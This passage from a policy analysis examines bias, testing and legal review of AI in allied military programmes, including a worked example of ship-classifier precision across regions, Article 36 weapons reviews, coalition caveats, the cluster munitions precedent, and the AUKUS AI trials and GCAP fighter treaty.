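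Washington also has a legal reason to keep measuring uneven errors. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that reducing bias may be an obligation under the law of armed conflict, because attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. Hegseth's definition of responsible AI requires DoD to stay within the law. If Bruun and Bo are right, an American programme would still have to check whether its software overlooks some civilians more than others, even after abandoning "equitable". However, states have not settled what the law requires here, and Bruun and Bo say the specific requirements remain to be worked out.

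### One classifier in two seas

Partners can agree on what bias means and still be unable to remove it. For example, two partners might use a classifier that finds 90 per cent of military vessels and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones, with the same error rates for both partners. In the first partner's waters, 10 per cent of vessels are military, compared with 2 per cent in the second's.

| Per 1,000 vessels | First region | Second region |
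|---|---|---|
| Military vessels | 100 | 20 |
| Civilian vessels | 900 | 980 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 18 |
| Wrong flags | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 27% |

An officer can expect two in three flags to be right in the first region but only slightly more than one in four in the second, because warships there are rare and the software has many civilian ships to mistake for them. An officer who learned to trust the software in the first region would trust it far too much after transferring to the second.

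The share of flags that are right is called precision. It depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate b, which is the share of vessels that are military:

precision = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

To match the first region's precision in the second, the classifier can wrongly flag only one vessel for every two it flags correctly. With 18 correct flags, that allows 9 wrong ones among 980 civilian vessels, a false-alarm rate of about 0.9 per cent. The classifier would have to make fewer than a fifth as many false alarms and still find just as many warships.

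No adjustment can give both regions the same error rates and the same precision. Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a study of scores that American courts use to predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The reason is visible if the formula is rearranged, with P for precision:

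f = d × b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − P) ÷ P

If d, f and P are each the same in both regions, then b ÷ (1 − b) must be too, so the base rates are equal. The two trivial exceptions are a classifier that never raises a false alarm and one that never finds a military vessel.

The partners therefore have to choose a measure based on whose risk they want to equalise. Equal error rates protect civilian crews equally, since a fishing boat has a 5 per cent chance of a wrong flag in either sea, while equal precision lets officers trust flags equally in both. None of the six clauses specifies which measure to use. One state could correctly find that the error rates match and certify the classifier as fair, while another could correctly find that most of its flags in the second region are wrong and reject it.

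Base rates also change during a conflict. If merchant ships leave an area, military ships make up more of the traffic and a larger share of flags is correct. If an enemy fleet disperses among fishing boats across a wider area, a smaller share is correct. A precision figure from peacetime trials may therefore be wrong on the first day of a war, even if the software has not changed.

### How one partner's data becomes another's errors

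The example so far has assumed that the classifier has the same error rates everywhere. In practice they would probably vary, because a machine-learning model learns from the examples its makers have. Suppose the first partner supplies most of the training images, which show steel trawlers in cold water as its own radar records them, while the second partner's waters are full of small wooden boats. Few of these boats appear in the training images, so the model assigns each one to the category its learned features match best, which may be "military".

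Sensors add a separate problem, because a model can learn to rely on the sharpness or background noise of one radar, which mean nothing on another. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore gives data from sensors with matching characteristics as an example of accurate training data. It also wants the data to reflect the real distribution of what the system will encounter.

As with pooled reliability trials, an average can hide differences between regions. Suppose 95 per cent of the civilian vessels in the test come from the first region, where the false-alarm rate is 4.5 per cent, and 5 per cent come from the second, where it is 14.5 per cent. The overall rate is still exactly 5 per cent (0.95 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 14.5). But for every 1,000 vessels in the second region, the software would raise about 142 false alarms and 18 correct flags, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

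SIPRI's 2025 report traces bias to society, to developers' choices, and to use. Developers often have to use proxies, indirect signs of something they cannot measure, such as raised arms for surrender. A proxy that works in one country can fail in another. Bruun and Bo give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers commonly use them. Bias can also develop later, through use. A system that learns from its users' feedback may come to reflect their preferences, and in a coalition the partner with the most operators would presumably influence it most.

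Biased software can misidentify civilians as threats or fail to detect them. If it has learned to classify groups of armed young men as fighters, it may misclassify a hunting party. If it estimates civilian presence from phone activity, it will undercount people with little phone or internet access, and a commander may approve an attack based on that low estimate. A missed civilian is a harder error to catch than a misidentified one, because an officer can review a flagged person but has nothing to review when the software reports an empty area.

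The evidence for these mechanisms is qualitative. SIPRI's researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and held a workshop in Stockholm in February 2025 with 15 participants from government, industry, civil society, academia and the ICRC. The participants worked through hypothetical cases involving attacks on people, attacks on objects, and software that estimates civilian injury. This method is good at finding ways a system could go wrong, but it does not measure how often any fielded system does. The report contains no error rates by region or group that partners could use as a benchmark. The civilian evidence that training data produces uneven errors is much stronger, but its figures do not apply to radar or infrared images of ships.

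### What partners can do about it

A shared test set is the most obvious remedy. Each partner contributes images from its own waters and sensors and keeps them out of the training data. The set needs enough images from each region, and more from a quiet region than from a busy one. By the formula used for reliability trials, testers need 59 civilian vessels with no false alarms to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent, and 332 to show that it is below 0.9 per cent.

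Better data can conflict with other principles. Bruun and Bo warn that making a data set reflect local people more closely requires collecting more information about them, which can expand surveillance and infringe privacy. Pictures of hulls pose little of this risk, but records of individual boats' movements or radio conversations pose it directly. An Indian evaluator, who would assess both fairness and privacy, could find that improving one worsens the other.

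Partners could also report results by region, as they would report reliability trials by condition, with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each sea area, sensor and type of vessel. Each state could then calculate precision from its own estimate of local traffic without revealing that estimate. Japan's guideline already suggests several tools from DoD's toolkit, including FairML, which examines whether attributes such as gender and race influence a model's predictions, and the What-If Tool, which compares performance across subsets of the data. Engineers could use the What-If Tool to compare sea areas as easily as groups of people. The Australian Department of Defence already requires Accountable Officers to monitor and report on how they detect and correct unintended bias, and regional figures would give them something specific to report.

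If the model performs badly in a partner's region, the partner can retrain it on its own data. This is probably the best fix when the problem is unfamiliar boats or a different radar, but the national version then needs its own tests. It may also become worse at recognising ships elsewhere, which matters if the partner's navy later joins an operation in another sea. Britain's rules for foreign AI still apply when Britain does further training itself.

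The simplest remedy is to set a separate cut-off score for each region, above which the software flags a ship. But a stricter cut-off misses more warships. If the scores of civilian and military vessels follow two bell curves of equal width, raising precision in the second region from 27 to 67 per cent by moving the cut-off alone would lower the partner's detection rate from 90 to about 68 per cent. Out of 20 military vessels, the software would miss about six instead of two, while false alarms would fall from 49 to about seven.

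Whether that is a good exchange depends on the mission. A patrol that sends a boat to look at every flagged ship can tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a warship. The stricter setting is easier to defend if the flags go to officers who choose missile targets. The partners could let each state choose its own cut-off, provided the software displays and records the setting. Otherwise, an officer who receives another state's flags in a combined operation will not know how sceptical to be of them.

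Separate settings also raise the question of whose standard applies in a third country's waters. The UK Ministry of Defence always applies British law and ethics to AI that it uses abroad, but says the AI should also be compatible, as far as reasonably practicable, with the legal and ethical considerations of the country where British forces use it. A British ship operating off Japan would therefore have some reason to consider Japan's idea of acceptable bias, even if Japan had no part in building the software.

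Data and settings cannot remove every uneven error, so Bruun and Bo also recommend limits on use. When software only advises, they call for several layers of verification before anyone acts on its output. Users of an autonomous weapon may be unable to check anything after activating it, so they would have to restrict it beforehand to situations with little risk of bias, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. For the ship classifier, that could mean accepting its flags for warships of known classes in open water but having human analysts identify armed fishing boats near a coast.

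## Legal review and the right to refuse a use

Partners can negotiate how many trials to fly or how many false alarms to accept, but they cannot agree to set aside the law of armed conflict, which binds all of them. An agreement between governments binds only those governments, so it cannot remove the protection that the law gives to civilians in a third country. Some partners have further duties under weapons treaties they have joined, and a joint programme cannot release them from those either. The United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, for example, have joined the 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions, while the United States and India have not.

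States check weapons against these rules through a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires this review whenever a party to the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The party must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances.

### Who owes a review

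| Party | In Additional Protocol I? | Basis for reviews | Published procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Its own policy | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes, since 1998 | Article 36 | Yes |
| Japan | Yes, since 2004 | Article 36 | Little detail |
| Australia | Yes, since 1991 | Article 36 | Yes |
| India | No | No treaty duty under Article 36 | None known |
| NATO | Not a state | Each member's own duties | Left to members |

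The United States set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the protocol, according to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006). It still treats them as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind every state. A US statement in CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* explains that American lawyers first check whether the law of war would ban a weapon outright, and later review each operation that uses it. Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review for autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver issued under the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service, but allies have no right to be told. The Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive the legal review too, since it rests on policy, but a waiver would not make an unlawful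 weapon lawful.

India's practice is hard to establish. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, found that among states outside the protocol, only the United States and Israel are known to review weapons. India told the Geneva talks that autonomous weapons must respect distinction, proportionality and precaution (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *Statements during GGE LAWS March 2025*, 2025). It also wants a political declaration based on the eleven guiding principles that the Geneva group agreed in 2019, according to *India and the Global LAWS Debates* by MP-IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi. One of those principles repeats the wording of Article 36 almost exactly, but ties the review to the obligations a state already has. India has therefore endorsed the idea of a review without clearly accepting a duty to conduct one. Its ETAI framework is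 no substitute for a legal review, since an evaluator can find software robust and fair without asking whether its use would be lawful.

India may still be required to review its weapons. The ICRC argues that a state forbidden to use illegal weapons must logically check whether its weapons are legal. Buchan finds a similar duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which India has joined and which requires states to "ensure respect" for the law. In his view, this obliges every state to review a weapon before fielding it, though not during early research, and only against the law of armed conflict. State practice gives this limited support, since fewer than 20 states are known to carry out reviews, although more than 170 are parties to the protocol.

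Japan has a duty under Additional Protocol I to review the legality of new weapons, but there is little public information on how it does so. The legal experts on the panel that screens its AI projects could do part of the review. In 2022, Japan joined Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in proposing principles and good practices for autonomous weapons. Two NATO members, the United States and Türkiye, are not parties to the protocol, so the alliance cannot assume that all its members have the same duty of review.

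### How a review works

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) gives one of the clearest public accounts. Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry out the British reviews. Combined with the ICRC's guide, their procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The lawyers decide whether the item needs a review. The British list includes sights, laser designators, data links and software that processes target data. A new tactical radio may not need one, and the lawyers record that decision too.
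2. They gather evidence from tests, live firing and computer modelling. The ICRC's guide also recommends looking at the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon affects and the injuries it causes.
3. They check whether any treaty or customary rule that binds their own state specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as the law does with poison.
4. If no specific rule applies, they turn to general ones, such as the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on unnecessary suffering. They consider the normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.
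5. They approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions that go into the operating procedures or rules of engagement.

British lawyers carry out legal reviews when the ministry first commits money to a capability, when it commits to buying the equipment, and when the equipment enters service. One lawyer leads the review, the procurement team checks that the draft describes the technology correctly, and a second lawyer signs the result. In an emergency, the first advice can be oral. Other states have used committees. The Belgian, Norwegian and Dutch committees in the ICRC's 2006 survey drew mainly on defence staff, including military doctors and engineers.

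Autonomy makes the fourth step harder. A commander normally applies the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution on the day of an attack. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) argues that if software makes part of that assessment, reviewers have to consider those rules in advance. Buchan gives the example of an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes civilians well at low speed in good weather and badly at high speed on rough ground. The reviewer can approve it with a checklist of conditions for commanders. For the escort jet, a reviewer might approve supervised mode over open sea but require a person to approve each shot near a fishing fleet.

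Buchan also warns that a good test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". That seems too strong for the conditions testers covered, where hundreds of varied trials are real evidence, but it is a fair warning about untested conditions. A reviewer who has results but no explanation has good reason to limit the approval to the tested conditions.

Article 36 does not require reviewers to apply ethical principles, so the escort jet could pass a British legal review and still fail JSP 936, for instance if the ministry considered its bias unacceptable.

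Outsiders can rarely check the quality of a review, because states usually classify the results. A British armed forces minister told Parliament that a review had found depleted uranium weapons permissible. According to the campaign group Article 36, citing a Guardian story, he later apologised because no such review had taken place. The ICRC notes that parties to the protocol may ask one another about their review procedures. Britain, Japan and Australia cannot use that right with the United States or India, which are not parties.

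### Why joint development strains the process

Partners can share test results, but a party to the protocol cannot adopt another state's legal conclusion. A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review, and the ICRC states that the buyer "cannot simply rely" on the seller's view or on another government's. Britain reviews equipment even when an ally already uses it, because states have different obligations and interpret shared ones differently. Mutual recognition can therefore shorten the second step of a review but cannot replace the last three.

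Each state's lawyers also need enough information to reach their own view, so a partner that withholds code or training data obstructs their review as well as the testing. Goussac and Liivoja report in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that contracts and proprietary rights can stop industry from sharing performance data with states. The ICRC advises buyers to obtain all relevant information before they sign, which in joint development means before the programme agreement. If the lawyers don't get the data, they can ask for their own trials, approve a narrower use or advise against the aircraft.

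Two lawyers can review the same system and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Suppose the shared translation model also collected a whole city's phone traffic to identify threats. A British reviewer would have to consider human rights law, including the European Court of Human Rights' tests for mass surveillance, though lawyers dispute how far those tests apply in wartime. India and the United States are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so their lawyers would not have to apply the tests. The British lawyer might restrict the collection while the Indian and American lawyers allowed it.

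The UK Ministry of Defence requires another legal review after any change in a system's use or capability. Buchan would limit this to material changes. He would require a new review if a program that guards a state's own networks were turned into one that attacks enemy networks, but not if a drone were made lighter to save fuel. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their service life. If the escort jet received an update every month and Britain, Japan and Australia each treated it as a change in capability, their lawyers would have to conduct 36 reviews a year in total.

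The partners could agree in advance on a range of behaviour that all their lawyers have examined, and seek new reviews only for updates that take the jet outside that range. They would need test results to identify those updates, which is another reason to settle access to data early. British lawyers already keep in touch with allied reviewers, partly through exchange posts, and hosted a forum for 14 states in 2015. Such contacts could expose a disagreement before engineers build the disputed function. Any partner that later joined a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would also have to review the jet again.

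### Does software that recommends targets need a review?

Lavender and similar tools do not fire anything, so whether they need a legal review depends on whether they count as a "means of warfare". Buchan uses a common definition, under which equipment is a means of warfare if it directly affects a force's offensive capability. He concludes that software that identifies targets needs a review even when people make the final decision, while navigation and terrain-mapping software does not. Britain's list is consistent with this conclusion, since it includes software for processing target data.

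The United States reviews a narrower category, "weapons or weapon systems", and a 1979 Army regulation limits a weapon system to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. A target-recommendation tool that is not part of a missile could fall outside that definition. Partners might then share a tool that only British lawyers had to review, leaving no American legal analysis to compare.

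Legal review of decision-support tools can establish things that the officer using them cannot, such as how often a tool mistakes civilians for fighters and whether its display leaves time to check. The practical argument against review is that whether an attack is proportionate depends on who is near the target at that moment, which no lawyer can know years earlier, and that an officer, perhaps with a legal adviser, still has to decide. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision-support software can weaken the judgment on which lawful conduct depends, partly because people defer to machines. If so, the officer's presence is a poor reason to skip the review.

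Goussac and Liivoja recommend looking at what the software does and whether international law regulates that function, rather than arguing over its label. This is probably easier for a coalition, because partners can agree that a tool affects targeting without agreeing that it is a weapon. It would not settle what to do when an ally shares only the tool's output. Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a means of warfare, and a list of coordinates from an ally does not obviously qualify. A state could insist on reviewing the practice of relying on such lists, as a method of warfare. The Cove proposes that Australia review decision-support software again whenever somebody updates or retrains the model.

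### Caveats, refused missions and withheld support

A state whose lawyers or ministers object to a use can impose a national caveat on its own forces. Several governments imposed caveats in Afghanistan, where NATO led the international force from 2003 to 2014. Germany kept most of its troops in the north and allowed only limited help elsewhere. Other governments restricted night operations or offensive missions, or required approval from their capitals before troops could move.

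The restrictions let governments with sceptical parliaments take part, but they kept commanders from sending troops where they needed them most. American, British, Canadian, Danish and Dutch forces did much of the heaviest fighting in the south. At their 2006 Riga summit, the allies agreed to relax some restrictions and to help one another in emergencies, but many restrictions remained. In 2008 Canada agreed to stay in Kandahar only if another ally sent about 1,000 more soldiers, and US Defense Secretary Robert Gates warned of a two-tiered alliance. No one can say how many troops would have stayed at home without the restrictions.

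A geographic caveat is easy to police because allies can see whether German troops have left northern Afghanistan. A caveat against striking targets that an AI model selected would be much harder to apply, because staff may be unable to trace a target to its source. They need a technical way to do so, for example a label that stays attached to each target and records which software contributed to it.

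States can also refuse individual targets. Coalition air headquarters have often included national representatives, known as red card holders, who can keep their country's aircraft off a particular target. An Australian commander who doubts an ally's recommendation can also refuse it, and The Cove ends its account of the ninety-second decision by reminding officers that they can say no. Refusing keeps a state's own forces out of an attack, but the ally may still strike the target with its own aircraft.

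Withholding data or bases puts more pressure on the partner. When Germany sent Tornado reconnaissance aircraft to Afghanistan in 2007, its parliament's mandate restricted sharing their pictures with the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their airspace to attack Libya, so the aircraft had to fly from England around the Iberian peninsula, but they still reached their targets. Withholding can be more effective when a shared model depends on one partner's data, but it works best before training. Afterwards, the state can stop sending new recordings but cannot easily remove what the model has learned from earlier ones.

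### The cluster munitions precedent

Allies have already negotiated a rule for operating beside a partner that uses a weapon they have banned. Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode at first and later kill civilians. Parties to the 2008 convention promise never to use them or help anyone else use them. The ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* explains that, during the negotiations, several countries feared these promises would prevent them from operating with states outside the treaty.

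Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions was the compromise, and it lets parties take part in military operations with non-parties that might use cluster munitions. Parties still may not develop, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use where the choice of munitions is within their "exclusive control". According to openparliament.ca, a witness from the Canadian side told a parliamentary committee that negotiators chose those words because they worried that a soldier who only called for another state's artillery or air support might later be accused of requesting cluster munitions.

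States still disagree about whether Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions limits the ban on assistance. Human Rights Watch (2010) argues that it permits joint operations only if the party does not assist with a prohibited act. Human Rights Watch (2011) reports that 13 states had by then taken this or a similar view, including the NATO members Belgium, Norway and Slovenia. Canada read the article's list of forbidden acts as exhaustive, and so considered anything not on it permissible in a combined operation. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2011) argues that parties must also discourage others from using the weapons, and that the same treaty can hardly let them help. Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention* records that a British parliamentarian asked in June 2025 whether the government's reading would survive a legal challenge.

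A similar clause for AI could let an Australian unit call for American air support without asking which mode the aircraft will use. If the Australians alone could choose the mode, they would not be allowed to request unsupervised attacks. This arrangement would work for a radio call between two forces with separate equipment.

A rule limited to exclusive control would work badly for a shared system, because control is rarely exclusive. If three partners jointly set the escort jet's rules for selecting targets, no single partner controls the choice, so the rule would cover none of them. A test of effective control would be stricter. Another witness in the Canadian debate, who thought Canada's proposed exceptions too broad, used that test, according to openparliament.ca. This witness held that troops may call in an ally's strike as long as they do not effectively control the tactical decisions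 that follow. Under this test, a partner in the escort jet could be answerable for settings it helped to choose, even if it had no veto over the other partners.

The precedent is stricter on development, since Article 21 does not allow a party to develop or produce the banned weapon with a non-party. Japan's refusal to develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement fits that model well, and Japan could still take part in joint operations with an ally that uses such weapons.

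Two differences weaken the comparison. First, no treaty bans autonomous weapons, so partners would be writing an exception to national policies, which each government can change by itself. Second, as with caveats, an AI function is much harder to recognise than a bomb. According to Human Rights Watch (2010), many parties to the landmine treaty have agreed that they may not knowingly gain a military benefit from an ally's mines. If states applied that rule to AI, it could cover an officer who only reads a shared intelligence feed.

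### Responsibility for an ally's unlawful attack

A state that launches an attack is responsible for it, even if an ally's software chose the target. If the ally attacks and the state only helps, perhaps by supplying data, fuel or part of the model, Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility applies. The UN's International Law Commission completed these rules in 2001. Under Article 16, the state is responsible for its help only if it knew the circumstances of the unlawful act and the act would also have been unlawful if the state had committed it. The rules are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law in 2007.

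The second condition explains why the cluster munitions convention needed its own ban on assistance. The United States never joined the convention, so its use of the weapon does not break the treaty, and Britain would not be assisting a treaty violation. By contrast, the law forbids every state from deliberately attacking civilians.

Lawyers disagree about the first condition. The text of Article 16 requires only knowledge, but the commission's commentary adds that the state must give its help with a view to facilitating the unlawful act. On this stricter reading, a government that supplies training images to improve an ally's accuracy would almost never be responsible, even if it expected some misuse. Others hold that knowledge, or near certainty, is enough, and that a state cannot avoid responsibility by deliberately not asking how its help will be used. The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the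 Geneva Conventions argues that the duty to ensure respect for them forbids states to assist violations, whatever they intend. The United States disputes broad readings of that duty.

AI makes the question of knowledge harder because partners' knowledge is often statistical. Suppose Britain helps train the ship classifier and learns that it wrongly flags 14.5 per cent of civilian vessels in one region. Britain then knows that errors will happen, but not which vessel an ally will attack, or whether the attack will be unlawful or an honest mistake after proper checks. On most readings, the figure alone would not make Britain responsible. The position changes if Britain keeps supplying data after learning that the ally fires on flagged vessels without checking them.

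Exchanging error rates is the best way to find out whether a shared system is safe, but it also gives each partner knowledge that a court could later use against it. A government advised to limit its liability might therefore prefer not to ask. Partners could reduce that temptation by writing into the agreement what happens when one of them reports a serious fault, such as suspending the function in the affected region until the others have examined the fault. A state that reported the fault and stopped its help would be in a much stronger legal position than one that had avoided finding out.

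## What joint programmes have agreed and built

The escort jet is hypothetical, but several of the same governments are paying for real projects that raise the same questions. They have published far more about the projects' purpose and cost than about who controls the AI or how well it works. DoD has run the AI Partnership for Defense, a general forum on responsible AI, since September 2020. It began with 13 countries and moved from principles to discussing particular uses. As The National Interest observed in 2022, however, American cooperation tended to be limited to one country, one service or one purchasing programme, so partners have mostly had to deal with clashes project by project.

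The table groups the main cases by how the partners seem to settle disagreements. The labels are inferences, because the governments have not explained how they would handle a disagreement over AI.

| Project | Partners | Public basis | Apparent way of settling a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trials, 2023 and 2024 | Australia, UK, US | AUKUS announcements | National configurations |
| Undersea payloads | Australia, UK, US | Ministers' statement, 2026 | Probably national configurations |
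| New fighter | Italy, Japan, UK | Convention, 2023 | National configurations, with a stricter Japanese rule on exports |
| AI for uncrewed aircraft | Japan, US | Research arrangement, 2023 | Left open |
| Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark | Australia, with US-owned companies | Australian policy | One state's rules |
| Autonomous Systems Industry Alliance | India, US | Leaders' statement, 2025 | Left open |
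| Robotics research | India, Japan | Research arrangement, 2018 | A subject that neither forbids |

### Trials that exchanged AI models

Pillar I of AUKUS is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI. The three member governments have issued many statements about Pillar II but appear not to have published any agreement that sets rules for its AI.

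The AUKUS partners held their first joint AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. Drones from the three countries worked as a swarm to detect and track military targets, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*. The mission was surveillance only. The partners ran one another's AI models on their drones and retrained models in flight, which the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) lists among several world firsts.

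Engineers have to agree on at least the input image format and the output labels before one country's model can run on another's drone. A shared list of labels is also a small ethical agreement, because someone has to decide which vehicles count as military. The partners have not published their list.

Retraining a model in flight makes testing rules harder to meet. Britain now requires tests of old and new behaviour after an update, although it issued that directive after both reported trials. A team that updates a model during a mission has only minutes to run these tests, so they would have to be automatic. At ten recorded scenes a second, a computer could complete the 299 test runs behind a claim of 99 per cent reliability in 30 seconds. But the claim would hold only for conditions like those in the recordings, and teams usually retrain a model because conditions have changed. The published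 accounts do not describe what checks, if any, the updated models passed.

The next reported trial went beyond surveillance. It was part of Project Convergence, a US-hosted exercise, and the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* described it in August 2024. Several drones from each country shared airspace while a joint AI team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft. The drones let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy" targets on the ground. This sounds closest to the escort jet's approval mode, which every party accepts, so the trial probably didn't force the partners to choose between their formulas.

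The British announcement promises "context-appropriate meaningful human control". The phrase combines British wording, "context-appropriate", with "meaningful human control", a term the United States avoids in its rules. Because it appears in a British news story, it does not commit the United States or Australia. It is better evidence of how Britain understood the project than of what the three countries agreed.

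The UK government reported significant improvements since 2023 but gave no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of targets. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether retraining helped, or whether a model trained mainly by one country did worse on another's drones.

The partners plan to install the technology on national platforms once they have proven it. Commodore Rachel Singleton, who led Britain's side of the work, expected each country's personnel to use capabilities that all three had developed. Each partner would then install the shared models in its own aircraft, which allows national configurations. The partners have not explained who decides that a model is proven. JSP 936 requires a British officer to vouch for AI developed abroad, but it is not obvious how that applies to a model that three countries trained together.

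### AUKUS after the American review

DoD reviewed AUKUS in 2025, and the partnership survived. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025) reports that in December the three defence ministers repeated their intent to move "full steam ahead" and discussed how to deliver Pillar II projects faster. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* notes that critics had complained that Pillar II was slow compared with the submarine programme.

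On 30 May 2026 the AUKUS defence ministers announced the first "signature project", a set of payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. The American remarks in the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026) describe the payloads as adaptable and suited to several missions. According to the department's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities*, the project concerns the payloads and how they work with partners' forces.

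Sharing payloads could make conflicting rules easier to manage. A government that objects to one payload can leave it ashore and use the rest, which is simpler than proving that code in a shared aircraft is inactive. The government would still have to check the software that connects payloads to the vehicle, because that software may control when they operate.

The announcements do not specify whether the payloads are sensors, decoys or weapons, or how much the vehicles will decide by themselves. The omission matters more under water than in the air, because radio barely penetrates seawater and a submerged vehicle usually has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second. At 15 kilometres, a warning would take 10 seconds to reach the operator and an order to stop would take another 10 to return. With the 20 seconds' notice assumed for the escort jet, the operator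 would have no time to check even one target. If the partners ever arm such vehicles, human control would depend mainly on limits set before launch, where the American, British and Australian texts leave the most room for disagreement.

The ministers also promised to widen licence-free defence trade among the three countries, Squire Patton Boggs reports. Companies could then exchange controlled parts and technical data with less paperwork. This would remove one obstacle to comparing test evidence, but secret data and suppliers' commercial secrets would still limit what could be shared.

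### The fighter treaty

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) has a far more extensive legal basis. Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom announced in December 2022 that they would jointly develop a new crewed fighter for delivery by 2035. They signed a treaty in Tokyo a year later, and the UK government's *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2023) recorded its ratification in December 2024.

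The treaty created an international organisation with a Steering Committee of representatives from the three states, which gives direction, and an Agency, which runs the programme and signs the contracts. *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) reports that on 3 July 2026 the organisation awarded an 18-month development contract worth £4.6 billion to Edgewing, a joint venture of British, Italian and Japanese industry. The award followed months of delay over British funding, which angered Japan. The contract pays for the rest of the concept and assessment phase and for more detailed design. The partners are therefore probably deciding now what the aircraft's software must do, and those choices will be expensive to reverse.

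The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2024) contains the full treaty. None of its 67 articles mentions AI, autonomy or human control, although the preamble refers to emerging technology. A dispute about AI would come under general clauses:

| Article | What it provides | Likely effect on a dispute over AI |
|---|---|---|
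| 5 | Partners support the transfer of items and information among themselves, subject to law and national security | One partner can ask for test data, and another can withhold it on security grounds |
| 11 | The Agency must comply with each party's regulatory requirements | The strictest rule might apply to everyone, if AI policies count as regulation |
| 12 | The Agency may place contracts for one or two states' requirements, and coordinates qualification in support of national rules | Partners can have different functions, and each keeps its own approval |
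| 23 | National auditors may examine documents that the Agency holds | Auditors gain access, but legal reviewers and testers do not |
| 57 | Partners settle disputes about the treaty by consultation | No court or arbitrator can impose an answer |
| 65 | A partner may withdraw, normally 12 months after giving notice | An objecting state can leave, but must first meet its commitments |

The effect of Article 11 depends on what "regulatory requirements" means. If the term includes Japan's AI guideline, the Agency could not manage work for any partner, including Britain, on a lethal function that operates without human involvement. But the guideline is an internal ministry document, so the term more likely refers to rules such as those on airworthiness.

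Article 12 offers an easier option. Britain and Italy could ask the Agency to contract for a function that Japan does not want, and Japanese engineers would not have to write it. Japan would still sit on the committee that directs the Agency and contribute to its running costs. Tokyo would have to decide whether, under its guideline, helping to direct an organisation that buys the function counts as developing it. Japan has not published an answer.

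Article 12 also leaves approval to each state. The Agency coordinates the evidence that an aircraft is fit to fly, but this work supports each state's regulations and does not replace them. This matches the idea of exchanging evidence without accepting an ally's approval.

The treaty also makes the organisation internationally liable for its activities. This may protect the three governments from claims over the programme's conduct, such as an accident at one of its sites. It probably would not protect a partner whose air force carried out an unlawful attack, because firing the weapon would be the act of that state.

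The treaty leaves many details to "further arrangements" between the three governments. These cover how the Steering Committee takes decisions, how the partners approve each phase, and how the Agency handles procurement. Any common requirement on human control or testing would probably appear in these arrangements or in the contracts, and the governments appear to have published neither.

### Each partner's freedom to modify

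Japan made the right to modify its own aircraft a condition of joining the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). Its 2022 defence plan called for "freedom of modification" as well as interoperability with its ally the United States, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Global Combat Air Programme*. Japan's experience with the American F-35 helps explain why. "We have no freedom to modify the F-35," the retired general Sadamasa Oue complained, as quoted in Domino Theory's *GCAP One Plane Three Countries*.

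*The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK* (Marrone, 2025) describes the programme as based on equal rights and on each state's freedom to act and to modify the aircraft. Aviation Week journalist Tony Osborne told a British parliamentary committee that the aircraft should offer more of both freedoms than earlier generations did, according to a UK Parliament transcript. But the treaty does not contain the word "modification", and its preamble refers only to "freedom of action", so the precise right must come from other documents.

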